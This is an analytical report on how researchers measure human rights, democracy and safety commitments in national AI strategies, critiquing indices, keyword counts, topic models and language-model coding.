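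The reviewers want human rights to be the minimum, though they accept that governments may go further. One of their two best reasons is that the human rights framework already sets out what governments and companies must each do and entitles victims to a remedy, whereas the drafters of an ethics charter have to settle all this afresh. The other is that governments around the world recognise human rights, at least formally, so a government that violates them risks criticism abroad. A government that quietly drops its own ethics charter risks much less, and the reviewers suspect that some governments prefer ethics to human rights for this reason.

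The term "human-centric" is even harder to measure than "ethical". Many strategies, including Singapore's, use it, but drafters rarely define it. Bradley and colleagues suggest it could mean that human rights come before everything else, that a human stays involved at every stage of an AI process, or only that policy should focus on people, with no particular attention to their rights. Hungary's drafters plan to work out what "human-centred" means as part of an ethics framework.

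A word count cannot distinguish these three meanings. Shackelford, Asare and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?*, treat human-centred design as one of seven norms and measure how often related keywords appear in 27 national documents. Each use of the phrase raises a government's score, whichever meaning its drafters intended.

### Eight states in the Middle East and North Africa

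Digital Action's *New Report* (2026) similarly reviews Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates. Digital Action campaigns to protect democracy and human rights from digital threats. Its researchers looked for enforceable rights, independent oversight and a route to remedy.

They found that governments in the region increasingly use the language of ethical and responsible AI. Some have also issued governance frameworks, set up oversight bodies or drafted AI laws. But the safeguards needed to make these effective were weak, voluntary or absent, and countries further along in adopting AI did no better.

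Digital Action presents its review as the first close look at how these strategies relate to human rights. Bradley and colleagues had briefly covered four of the eight strategies in 2021. They found that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates concentrated on data governance and attracting business, while Egypt's strategy was a short statement of vision and priorities that did not mention human rights.

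Policy in the region is also changing quickly. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, by the Egyptian rights group AFTE, lists the country's first full strategy in 2021, a second version in 2025, guidelines on generative AI in March 2026, and several draft laws.

The researchers could not assess two of the eight countries. Morocco had not published any relevant policies. They could not find Tunisia's strategy, although the government and the media had both referred to it and Stanford HAI had listed it as announced as early as December 2020. Shackelford and colleagues similarly left out the United Arab Emirates because they found a website about its strategy but no policy document.

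A strategy that nobody can find fails a human rights standard whatever its content, because people cannot hold a government to commitments they cannot read, so Digital Action was right to report the missing documents as a finding.

Reviewers can also sort strategies into groups instead of testing them against one standard. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* (2026) distinguishes four approaches: security-anchored strategies rely on state control, innovation-led strategies put competitiveness first, rights-based strategies put rights first, and developmental strategies focus on public services and catching up technologically. This comes closer to measuring priority than a checklist does, because a strategy that passes every item on a checklist still has to go in one group. However, reviewers must judge what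 each government puts first, and they may well disagree.

### Democracy as content and as process

A government can show that it values democracy by promising to protect elections and public debate from AI, or by letting the public help write its strategy. Some governments will do only one of these.

Governments' promises about human rights and democracy usually have little substance. Norway's strategy states that AI in Norway should respect human rights and democracy, and Luxembourg's refers to "our democratic values", but neither passage by itself commits anyone to act. Denmark's promise to keep AI from disrupting democratic processes is more definite, but it appears under the heading of dignity, so a coder looking for a separate democracy principle could miss it.

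Governments often praise public engagement in their AI strategies, but they seldom say who may comment, when, or what officials must do with the comments. At most 39% of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded list public consultation as an approach.

In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined whether officials in 68 countries and the European Union invited public comment on their AI strategies, reviewed the comments, and made changes collaboratively. None of the countries did all three. Canada's 2026 consultation, which drew more than 11,000 submissions, would meet the first criterion. Meeting the other two depends on whether ministers can show what they changed as a result.

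This is a demanding test, and "collaborative" leaves room for judgement. It could also miss governments that changed their drafts after consultation without publishing a record of the changes. But a government that wanted credit for listening would have good reason to publish one, so finding no clear case among 68 countries is fairly strong evidence that few governments tried.

Aaronson and Zable defend participation mainly as a way to build trust. They argue that people who see their data misused may distrust both AI systems and the policymakers who regulate them. A government could accept this argument and value consultation only because it makes people more willing to use AI. Consultation also may not lead to a strategy that puts democracy first, since the people who respond may ask mostly for jobs. So holding a consultation should not count as stating that democracy is a priority.

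### The AI and Democratic Values index

Some organisations score whole countries instead of documents. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation, has published its AI and Democratic Values index every year since 2021. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, by CAIDP's founder, Rotenberg (2026), presents the sixth edition, which rates 90 countries, up from 30 in the first edition and 80 in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025).

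The scorers are people the centre has trained in its own AI policy clinic. Almost 1,500 of them, from more than 120 countries, contributed to the 2026 edition, which runs to 1,739 pages and 8,546 footnotes. They judge each country on 12 metrics and place it in one of five tiers. The metrics fall into three groups:

| What the scorers check | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Whether the government has endorsed an international text | OECD AI Principles; Universal Declaration of Human Rights; the Council of Europe's AI treaty; guidance on AI and privacy |
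| Whether it has put one into practice | OECD AI Principles; Universal Declaration; UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| What it does at home | Public participation (listed twice); accessible policy documents; an independent AI agency; algorithmic transparency |

The OECD's 2019 principles are non-binding guidelines. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty is the first binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join it.

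Rotenberg lists public participation as both the fifth and the eighth metric, so either the list contains a mistake or participation counts twice. He gives no weights. If the 12 metrics count equally, a government can earn a third of the points by endorsing four texts. One of the four is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which almost every government endorses, so that metric hardly distinguishes countries.

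Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are in the top tier in 2026. France and Germany are in the second. The United States has dropped to the third, which Rotenberg attributes to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments and its repeal of the previous administration's executive order on AI. India, which holds competitive elections, is in the fourth tier with China and Russia, so the index does not rate how democratic a country is.

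The index also does not rate a country's strategy. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that laws passed by individual American states may have improved the country's ranking. If so, its score partly reflects the work of lawmakers who had no part in the White House's plans.

The index also gives very different results from the table of rights. Four of the six top-tier countries (Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) do not appear in any row of Bradley and colleagues' 2021 table. The two are five years apart, but the more important difference is probably that the table is based on strategy documents, while the index rates countries as a whole. Rotenberg bases Canada's rating largely on its privacy law, its privacy commissioner's investigations of AI companies, its rules for automated decisions in government and its signature of the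 AI treaty. Canada's 2017 strategy, a research funding programme, would have done poorly under either method.

He also credits Canada with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that Parliament did not pass, as he notes elsewhere in the same presentation. The top tier therefore includes at least one country with no general AI law. A failed bill should earn no points in a measure of whether governments follow words with regulatory action.

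### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI, run by the Global Center on AI Governance, covers more countries and focuses more on whether governments carry out their policies. IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research, reports in *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* that investigators in South Africa led the first edition and worked with 160 researchers and 15 organisations to collect evidence on 138 countries and jurisdictions. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) reported that 39% of the countries had a national AI strategy and that most of the strategies were not enforceable.

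The second edition came out in July 2026. It covers November 2023 to September 2025, and the weakest area was governments' own use of AI in public services such as welfare, health care and policing, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The average score was 35 out of 100, Financial Nigeria reported. Researchers found evidence that governments had implemented their measures in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South.

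The results for the Global South also depend on what a review counts. The share of policy frameworks there with responsible AI content rose to 88%, but 78% of these frameworks are non-binding. Counting frameworks with responsible AI language would therefore give a much higher figure than counting those with binding rules.

An index has to combine such answers into one number, and the weights can decide which country ranks higher. Suppose country A scores 90 for its policy documents and 10 for implementing them, while country B scores 40 for both. With equal weights, A leads 50 to 40. If implementation counts for two thirds, B leads 40 to about 37. Both sets of weights are reasonable, but a reader interested in what governments do should look at the implementation score separately.

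Evidence of implementation is also biased, because researchers can record only what they can find. A government that publishes reports on its oversight will score better than one that does the same work without publishing anything. This may explain some of the gap between the Global South and other countries, but it is unlikely to explain why so many of the frameworks are non-binding.

### When the scorers are also campaigners

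The people who produce these indices want governments to adopt particular policies. CAIDP helped draft the Council of Europe's AI treaty and campaigned for it (as AI-Treaty-Now), and governments that endorse the treaty gain points in CAIDP's index. CAIDP, itself a civil society organisation, also does not allow a country that excludes civil society to reach the top tier.

The Global Center on AI Governance is just as open about its aims. Its *GCG Annual Report* (2026) introduces the index as placing human rights at the centre of global AI governance. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* says one of its purposes is to encourage governments to strengthen their commitments.

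Rotenberg replies, in effect, that the scores rest on objective, verifiable government actions, documented with primary sources and legal texts. This is a good answer to suspicions of favouritism by the scorers, because a reader can check whether Japan signed a treaty. It works less well for a metric such as "implemented the Universal Declaration", which takes a lot of judgement. It does not answer objections to the choice of questions. A business association could build an equally verifiable index from research budgets, new AI companies and the speed of planning permission for data centres, and the United States would probably rank near the top.

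A better defence is that governments wrote most of these standards themselves. They negotiated the covenants and endorsed the OECD principles, so it is reasonable to ask whether they keep to them. The defence is weaker for a treaty that a government has declined to sign, because the government then loses points for disagreeing with the people who made the index.

A stake in the results does not always make them flattering. Canada's foreign ministry paid for Bradley and colleagues' review, yet Canada does not appear in its table of rights. In CAIDP's case, the effect may also be small. With equal weights, the treaty metric accounts for about 8 points in 100, which could move a country across a tier boundary but not from the bottom tier to the top. CAIDP could show how much its campaign affects the results by publishing the tiers with and without that metric.

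## Counting words, modelling topics and coding with language models

Hand coding is slow, and adding one code to the codebook means reading every document again. Software can do part of the work by counting chosen words, finding groups of words that tend to occur together, or applying a codebook much as a human coder would. The researcher still has to choose a method. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at the University of Cambridge tried four ways of using software to analyse 63 United Nations texts. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports that they found no technical criterion for preferring one over the others.

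### Keyword counts

To count keywords, a researcher chooses words that stand for a value, extracts the text from the published files, counts the matches and divides by the length of the document. Most errors come from the choice of words. Here is another invented passage:

> AI will help the social security office find overpayments, and new rules on data security will protect patients' records. Better crop forecasts will improve food security. We will create the right conditions for start-ups, strengthen intellectual property rights and clarify who holds the rights to public data. Our armed forces will use AI to defend the country. If an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, that person will be able to appeal to an official.

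Suppose the researcher wants to know how often the passage mentions national security and human rights.

| Counting rule | Security | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| The words "security" and "rights" | 3 | 2 |
| Words that begin with "secur" or "right" | 3 | 3 |
| The phrases "national security" and "human rights" | 0 | 0 |
| A reader who looks for the meaning | 1 | 1 |

All five matches in the first row use the search words in the wrong sense, referring to welfare payments, patient records, harvests, patents and the ownership of data. The two sentences that a reader would count, on the armed forces and on appeals, contain neither word. Searching for whole phrases removes the false matches but still misses both sentences.

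Printing each keyword match with the words around it lets a person discard matches where the word is used in the wrong sense. Saheb (2024), in *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape*, used this technique to see whether governments attached rights, obligations or exceptions to the word "privacy". The technique still misses passages that never use the keyword.

### American and Chinese documents, word by word

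A comparison of American and Chinese AI policy used word counts to analyze 16 American documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, four national Chinese documents and a set of local Chinese plans. For each document, the researchers listed the 20 words with the highest tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a score that is high for words common in that document and rare in the others.

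The formula has more than one version. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), which applies tf-idf to the AI strategies of the Gulf states, gives a simple one:

tf-idf = (occurrences of the word ÷ total words in the document) × (number of documents ÷ number of documents that contain the word)

Most textbooks take the logarithm of the second part, which can change the ranking. Suppose one of ten strategies is 10,000 words long and uses "innovation" 100 times and "desalination" 10 times. All ten strategies use "innovation", but only this one uses "desalination". Without the logarithm, the two words tie at 0.01 (0.01 × 1 and 0.001 × 10). With it, "innovation" scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and "desalination" scores 0.0023.

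Tf-idf shows what is distinctive about a document, which may not be what the government cares about most. If every strategy mentioned human rights, the usual formula would score the phrase zero in all of them, even in a strategy that mentioned it on every page.

In the comparison of American and Chinese documents, seven words were on the lists of at least 75% of the Chinese documents, and no word was on the lists of that share of the American ones. The researchers conclude that American documents have a broader focus. But if the Chinese figure covers just the four national documents, a word needed to be on only three Chinese lists to reach 75%, compared with 12 American lists from three presidencies.

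Two congressional documents from the first Trump administration used ethics-related words significantly more often than Trump's 2019 executive order on AI did. The researchers see this as a sign of a gap between White House rhetoric and the work of Congress. But their significance test treats each word as an independent draw. A drafter who writes "ethical" once is likely to repeat it, so the test makes differences look more certain than they are.

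The researchers also counted how often each country mentioned the other. The full 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on AI mentions China 205 times and its executive summary 6 times, but those mentions make up 0.081% of the words in the report and 0.190% of the words in the summary. The same commission wrote both, so neither the count nor the share alone measures how much it worried about China.

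Word counts also miss context. An Obama-era report mentions China when discussing the mathematical ability of its students. Only two of the local Chinese plans mention America, and both refer to institutions, the Cleveland Medical Center and Utah State University. The researchers read and explained these matches, but in a bare count they would look like evidence of interest in the United States.

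Copied text is another problem for word counts. The researchers found more than 400 passages in the local Chinese plans that matched at least 70% of the characters in passages of the national action plan. Shenzhen and Nansha, for instance, had copied an entire section on health-care research. The researchers suggest that some local governments may have been showing loyalty to the Party. If so, a high count for health care in Shenzhen's plan is evidence of Beijing's priorities more than Shenzhen's.

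### Topic models

With a topic model, the researcher does not choose the words in advance. The most common kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Suppose a strategy is 60% topic A and 40% topic B, and "ethics" makes up 2% of the words in A and 0.1% of those in B. Then "ethics" should make up about 1.2% of the strategy (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.1%). The algorithm starts with the words in the documents and adjusts the topic shares and word probabilities until they fit the texts well.

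LDA ignores word order, so it represents "regulation must not hold back innovation" and "innovation must not hold back regulation" identically, though they state opposite priorities.

The researcher decides which words to delete or merge beforehand, how many topics to look for, how concentrated the topics should be, and what to call each one. Even a merge that looks harmless can affect how a value is measured. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024), which used a related program called Leximancer, did ten trial runs and then merged several terms by hand, including "information" with "data". Access to information is a freedom that citizens claim from governments, whereas it is more often companies that ask for access to data.

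Naming the topics takes just as much judgement, because LDA shows only which words tend to occur together. One way to check the names is to read some of the texts. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a study of financial news, checked each of its 18 topics by reading 20 articles, and kept a topic if at least 5 of them had substantive content on AI risk. This threshold is lenient, since up to 15 of the 20 could be about something else.

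Different documents can also have the same profile. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports how ten topics are distributed in American and EU policy documents. Two American bills on the AI workforce have identical shares for all ten. The CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared computing resources, differs from them by one percentage point on three topics and matches on the rest. A single topic accounts for 39% of each bill, and it may reflect stock phrases in congressional drafting more than the bills' aims.

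### Thirty-one strategies, three roles for the state

Researchers combined hand coding with LDA to analyse 31 national strategies from 2017 to 2021, hoping each method would offset the other's weaknesses. They started with 41 strategies but dropped seven because they could not find an English text and three, including those of France and Spain, because the documents covered more than AI.

The researchers coded 31 strategies by hand and found 13 functions that governments assigned to the state. All 31 covered human capital, meaning the training and recruitment of skilled people. Ethics, research and regulation each appeared in 24, and national security in 8. Human rights had no separate category and were counted under ethics. The researchers give several of these counts as fractions of 34 rather than 31, so the share for ethics is either 71% or 77%.

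They then sorted the functions into three roles:

| Role | Functions |
|---|---|
| Development | Research, AI in public services, digital infrastructure, national challenges |
| Control | Ethics, regulation, data, national security |
| Promotion | Human capital, support for companies, public awareness, international cooperation, financial support |

Next they ran LDA on the same texts with three topics and gave the topics the same three names. They had tried more topics, guided by four statistical benchmarks, but found the results harder to interpret. Control made up 39% of all the text, development 32% and promotion 28%. Control made up more than 70% of the German, Danish and Dutch strategies, and development made up more than 70% of the Japanese, South Korean and Russian ones.

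Finally, they averaged the two sets of percentages for each country. Most EU members came out as control countries. China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and some former Soviet bloc countries came out as development countries, and the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore as promotion countries.

The averages hide disagreements between the two methods. New Zealand's strategy was more than 70% control according to LDA, yet the country ended up in the promotion group, so the hand coding must have put promotion more than 40 percentage points ahead of control. With a gap that large, rereading the strategy would have been better than averaging the results.

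The roles are also a poor guide to values. Control combines ethics with national security, which here includes police use of AI, so a government that wants to protect people from police algorithms and one that wants to buy them could both score high on control. Promotion has five functions and the other two roles have four each, so a strategy that mentioned all 13 would count as 38% promotion and 31% each of the others.

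The three topics are weaker evidence for the three roles than they appear, because the researchers took the roles from earlier theory about what states do, and chose the number of topics and their names themselves. If they had chosen five topics, they might have found a different typology.

### Ethics policies from 24 countries

Saheb applied LDA to 57 documents on ethical AI from an OECD database. They came from 24 countries (counting Dubai, an emirate, as one) and two groupings, the EU and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia). The model produced 19 topics, which Saheb grouped by hand into six themes: principles, personal data protection, government use of AI, governance and monitoring, procedures, and the technical features of AI systems.

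Unlike most of the hand-built codebooks, this set has a topic for democracy, "common goods and democratic values", which covers disinformation as well as the use of AI for collective benefit. It also has two topics with "safety" in their names, but they cover self-driving cars and children online rather than the risks of advanced AI systems, which is what governments usually mean by safety when they set up AI safety institutes. A country's "safety" total based on these topics would therefore measure its interest in road tests and social media.

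Documents from the United States, India, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada emphasised "responsible AI" more than those from China and Dubai did. Saheb suggests that China and Dubai may be less engaged with the subject. The difference could also reflect how translators rendered the Chinese documents, or which documents the database held. The finding that leading AI countries cover a wider range of topics needs similar caution, because a government with more documents in the sample has more chances to mention each topic.

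### The George Mason University models

Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2025) at George Mason University addressed values more directly in *Entangled Narratives*, asking how countries narrate their values and priorities for AI. The team's later work covers 60 sets of documents: the plans of 53 countries and the EU, and reports from six UN or UN-linked organisations.

In *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, Singh, Dua and Shehu ran thousands of LDA models with different settings to avoid depending on one arbitrary number of topics. They merged the resulting 2,400 candidate topics into 18. This handles the choice of settings better than picking one model that looks sensible, but it leaves the meaning of the topics open to interpretation.

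One topic was prominent in the documents of the EU and 30 mostly European countries. Spain shared another with Turkey and much of Latin America, while the United States, China and Canada each had a topic of their own. Singh and colleagues conclude that the plans do not fit a simple picture of great powers and followers.

Some of these patterns may come from shared vocabulary. Spanish-speaking governments often organise their plans around *ejes*, or axes, and the label for the topic that Spain shares with Latin America includes "productive axis". The governments may have learned from each other, as the team suggests, or they may only use the same word for a section of a plan.

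The researchers also find a concern for "federal and democratic processes" in the American and EU topics that is missing from the Chinese one. But Americans call their national government "federal", so the word will appear in almost any American policy document, whatever its drafters think of democracy. Topics can therefore mislead in the same way as keyword counts.

Singh and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the topic labels from each topic's most probable words. The label for Canada's topic includes "Brain Research & AI Faculty", and the label for a topic prominent in the Greek, Latvian and Cypriot plans includes "Tourism & Short-Term Contracts". They had chosen LDA partly because newer generative models hallucinate, so it's odd that they used one for the step that depends most on interpretation.

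Topic modelling results change with the mix of documents. George Mason University's *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* (2025) found that the American, Chinese and Japanese strategies shared a main topic when it modelled national strategies alone, but not when it added documents from ministries and regulators. In the analysis with UN reports, each of the three had a distinct topic. A topic model describes each document relative to the others in the collection, so adding a health agency's reports can move two governments closer together or further apart even if their strategies stay the same.

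None of the 18 topics isolates ethics or human rights across countries. The closest topic, whose label includes freedom of expression, discrimination and indigenous rights, is prominent only in Mexico's plan. The team covered ethics in a separate 2025 article, *The ethics of national artificial intelligence plans*, listed in George Mason University's *Team Products*.

The team also modelled ministry-level documents from 38 countries, leaving out the national plans, and found five topics: the economy (in 36 countries), contracts and liability (35), transport (33), data and governance (30), and education and training (30). Since each topic appears in at least 30 countries, its presence does little to distinguish governments, as with ethics in the hand-coded studies.

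### EU policies before and after the AI Act

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) models the topics in eight EU documents. An expert group that advised the European Commission published four of them in 2019 and 2020. The others are the AI Act of 2024 and three guidance documents from 2025.

The researchers used BERTopic, a newer method that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups sentences with similar numbers, and finds the words that set each group apart. In a trial on three documents, they judged it more accurate than LDA and easier to interpret, using hand coding as the benchmark.

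BERTopic produced 227 groups, of which about 14% were too incoherent to interpret. Two of the researchers independently assigned up to three themes to each remaining group and then agreed on a joint list of 100. The procedure is sensible, but much of the result comes from two experts reading lists of words. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) extends the same combination of methods to supranational AI instruments.

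Golpayegani and colleagues report that the EU moved from aspirational ethics to enforceable law, and that attention to the environment and the future of work declined, while risk and data protection stayed prominent throughout. But the early documents are all non-binding advice, and the later ones are a law and guidance on complying with it. Legislators have to write about documentation and enforcement, and have little reason to discuss the future of work in a regulation about products. The model would have shown a shift even if the EU's values had stayed the same. To test whether those values changed, the researchers would need to compare documents of the same kind, such as the Commission's successive AI plans, none of which is among the eight documents studied.

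### Fifty-six strategies and no blocs

*How countries write their AI futures*, a May 2026 article by Antoine and Chalmers, tests the common idea that governments follow an American, European or Chinese model. Antoine and Chalmers took the latest strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, an online collection of AI policy documents that they co-founded. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They describe the scoring as text-based rather than keyword-based, so two governments can score alike while using different words.

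A clustering algorithm then sorted the countries into four groups.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation), the largest | France, Germany, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Argentina |
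| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

None of the three supposed models has a cluster of its own. EU members appear in all four clusters, Germany shares one with Saudi Arabia, and China shares one with India and Japan. The United States' position depends on using the 2025 Action Plan. Antoine and Chalmers note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the country elsewhere.

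This is good evidence against using the three models to guess what a strategy emphasises. It is much weaker evidence that governments' values don't form blocs, because democracy, human rights and safety are not among the eight themes. People who talk about a Chinese model usually mean the power of the state over citizens, which no theme measures. Two governments that write equally often about better public services would get similar scores, even if one plans to let citizens challenge automated decisions and the other plans to use the same systems for surveillance. A ninth theme for rights might well separate China from India and Japan.

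Antoine and Chalmers also combine the themes into two summary measures. "Governance orientation" weighs ethics and regulation against growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" records how much a strategy stresses delivery, including growth, innovation, public services and data. Growth and innovation count towards both, so the measures are not independent. The first measure also implies a trade-off between ethics and growth, whereas many governments, including Canada's, argue that trust leads to adoption.

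The George Mason models found an EU cluster and x.Machina did not, probably because their methods treat wording differently. The George Mason models use LDA, which groups documents by vocabulary, and EU governments share much administrative language. Antoine and Chalmers designed x.Machina's scores to ignore wording.

### Language models with a codebook

A large language model can apply a codebook. The researcher gives it the definitions and the text and asks which categories apply, ideally with a quotation to support each answer. A capable model should recognise that the invented sentence about appeals concerns rights, which all the keyword rules missed. The researcher can also include democracy as a category, whereas a topic model produces one only if the words happen to group that way.

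The researcher must still choose a model, word the instructions and decide whether a passage can belong to several categories. A plan to use facial recognition at borders while protecting travellers' privacy, for example, could be coded as security, privacy or both. If the researcher has the model summarise long documents before coding, the summaries may leave out a brief commitment to human rights.

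The best evidence on how language models perform comes from a survey of innovation policy run by the OECD and the European Commission. National experts describe each policy by choosing from fixed lists of instruments, target groups and themes. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, complete the same survey for 845 policies in Canada, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Türkiye, using web pages the experts had cited. They report agreement of 84% to 95%.

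That figure is the share of policies for which the model and the expert had at least one label in common, which is an easy test to pass.

| | Instruments | Target groups | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies with at least one label in common | 85% | 95% | 84% |
| Labels the experts assigned | 1,281 | 3,828 | 1,895 |
| Labels the model assigned | 2,336 | 4,727 | 3,013 |
| Most of the model's labels that could match | 55% | 81% | 63% |

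The last row follows from the two above it. Even if the model had found every instrument the experts chose, 1,055 of its 2,336 labels would still have no match.

Some overlap would also occur by chance. If an expert picks 5 of the 33 target groups and a model picks 6 at random, both slightly more than the averages here, they will share at least one about 66% of the time. The 95% for target groups is therefore less impressive than the 85% for instruments, where both sides chose fewer labels.

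The sample also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Cole and colleagues excluded policies when the web page had enough text but they could not extract a relevant instrument from it. In South Korea, they excluded 20% of all policies for this reason and kept 53%. If the excluded policies counted as failures, Korea's 88% for instruments would fall to about 64%.

The experts' labels are an imperfect standard for judging the model. The experts were filling in a long survey and may have left out labels that applied. They also knew things about their policies that the web pages did not mention. Some of the model's extra labels are probably right, but without a third reader there is no way to tell how many.

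Agreement was highest for labels with a concrete meaning, such as tax relief for firms that invest in research, and lowest for broad labels, such as "firms of any age" and "public research debates". The label "Ethical AI use" is closer to the broad ones.

Cole and colleagues also trained several models on GPT-4o's labels, and the best reproduced them with a score of 98 out of 100. This shows that GPT-4o applied its labels consistently, but consistent labels can still be wrong. For example, a coder could mark "human rights" every time a minister writes "trust".

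### Too many labels

Others have found the same tendency to assign too many labels. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted the use of language models to sort more than 950 AI governance documents by risk, sector and actor. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions that the models too readily label documents as covering a subject when governance language is present, and advises readers to treat the scores as broad patterns.

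National strategies are full of such language, so this bias matters for measuring values. A sentence promising "responsible, human-centred and trustworthy AI" could earn a government credit for rights, safety and democracy without committing it to anything.

### Five models and three experts

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute tested whether the choice of model matters in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*. They compared the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including America's 2025 AI Action Plan, South Korea's AI law and a French strategic review. For each pair, five language models summarised what both documents contained on 15 kinds of activity, such as protecting personal data or testing AI systems, then rated their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

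The models gave noticeably different scores when given the same instructions and material. They disagreed most about content authentication, meaning ways to show that a picture or text came from AI. Three AI safety researchers also rated two of the pairs, and the models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. Changing the model altered that gap by up to 0.7 points, while changing the researcher altered it by only about 0.3.

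In the ratings published by Semitsu and colleagues, two experts differed by about 0.8 points on average, and by nearly 1 point when comparing the British agenda with America's Action Plan, although Semitsu and colleagues describe the experts as agreeing closely. The models differed more from the experts than the experts did from each other, but part of that gap comes from the difficulty of the task.

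The test also leaves out the step most like coding, which is extracting the activities from each document and sorting them into the 15 categories. A single model, ChatGPT-5.2, had already done this. All five models and the experts worked from its list, and the experts also saw summaries written by a model. If ChatGPT-5.2 had overlooked a passage on privacy, it would have been missing from everyone's list. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model misses a commitment or invents one.

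Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for example by majority vote. This would reduce errors that differ between models but not errors they share, which may include a tendency to over-label. Better instructions might help more. The researchers gave the models no worked examples or detailed scoring guide, and think this explains much of the gap between the models and the experts.

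There are now much stronger models than GPT-4o, and stronger models than most of the five in the Japanese test, so error rates are probably lower today. But better models won't resolve vague definitions, because careful human coders disagree about them too.

Researchers can correct for a model's over-labelling by coding a random sample of strategies by hand. Suppose that human rights are a goal in 23 of 74 strategies, the figure Faveri and Bhasin report, and that a model marks 22 of those 23 but also 10 of the other 51. The model would then count 32 strategies, or 43% instead of 31%. Researchers would find from a large enough hand-coded sample that the model marks about 96% of true cases (the catch rate) and about 20% of the rest (the false-alarm rate). The corrected share is the observed share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives (0.432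 − 0.196) / (0.957 − 0.196), or 0.31.

This recovers the overall share but does not identify the 23 governments. To identify them, someone has to read the passages the model quoted for all 32. That is far less work than reading 74 strategies, but it will not reveal the one the model missed.

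## Measuring safety in strategies and summit declarations

Researchers can't measure how often a model mislabels a value until human coders agree on the right labels. Coders have the most trouble agreeing on safety, because governments use the word for at least four things: reliable products, protection against misuse of AI, national security, and preventing a catastrophe or a loss of human control.

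Here is a real passage for each. Two are from the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which governments signed at the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. One is from the declaration of the fourth summit, in New Delhi, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published. The other is a line from the American AI Action Plan of 2025 that appears in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

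| Meaning | Passage | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" | New Delhi declaration |
| Protection from misuse | "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse" | Bletchley Declaration |
| National security | "preventing our adversaries from free riding on our innovation and investment" | American AI Action Plan |
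| Catastrophe or loss of control | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | Bletchley Declaration |

None of the four sentences contains "safe" or "safety", so a search for those words would miss them all. A search for words beginning with "secur" would find only the sentence on reliability. The Bletchley sentence on misuse also covers the problem of controlling AI systems, so a careful coder would have to file it under two meanings.

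The meaning of "safety" also varies where the word appears. The Bletchley Declaration uses "safe" or "safety" 15 times. Eight of those uses refer to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, six refer to AI in general, and one is in the name of the summits.

### What stands next to "safety"

The words around a term can show what a government means by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, applied this idea to official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a 15-word window through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together.

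They then scored each pair by how much more often its words appeared together than chance would predict. Suppose "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows and "health" in 50. Chance would put both words in about 5 windows. If they share 20, the score is ln(20 / 5) ÷ −ln(20 / 1,000), or 0.35. A score of 0 means two words appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

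| Rank | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| 2 | Security (0.319) | Reliability (0.342) | Testing (0.226) |
| 3 | Trustworthy AI (0.270) | Risk mitigation (0.225) | Rights and interests (0.225) |
| 4 | Information security (0.202) | Auditor (0.225) | Threat (0.214) |
| 5 | Internal market (0.194) | Freedom (0.216) | Filing with the regulator (0.196) |

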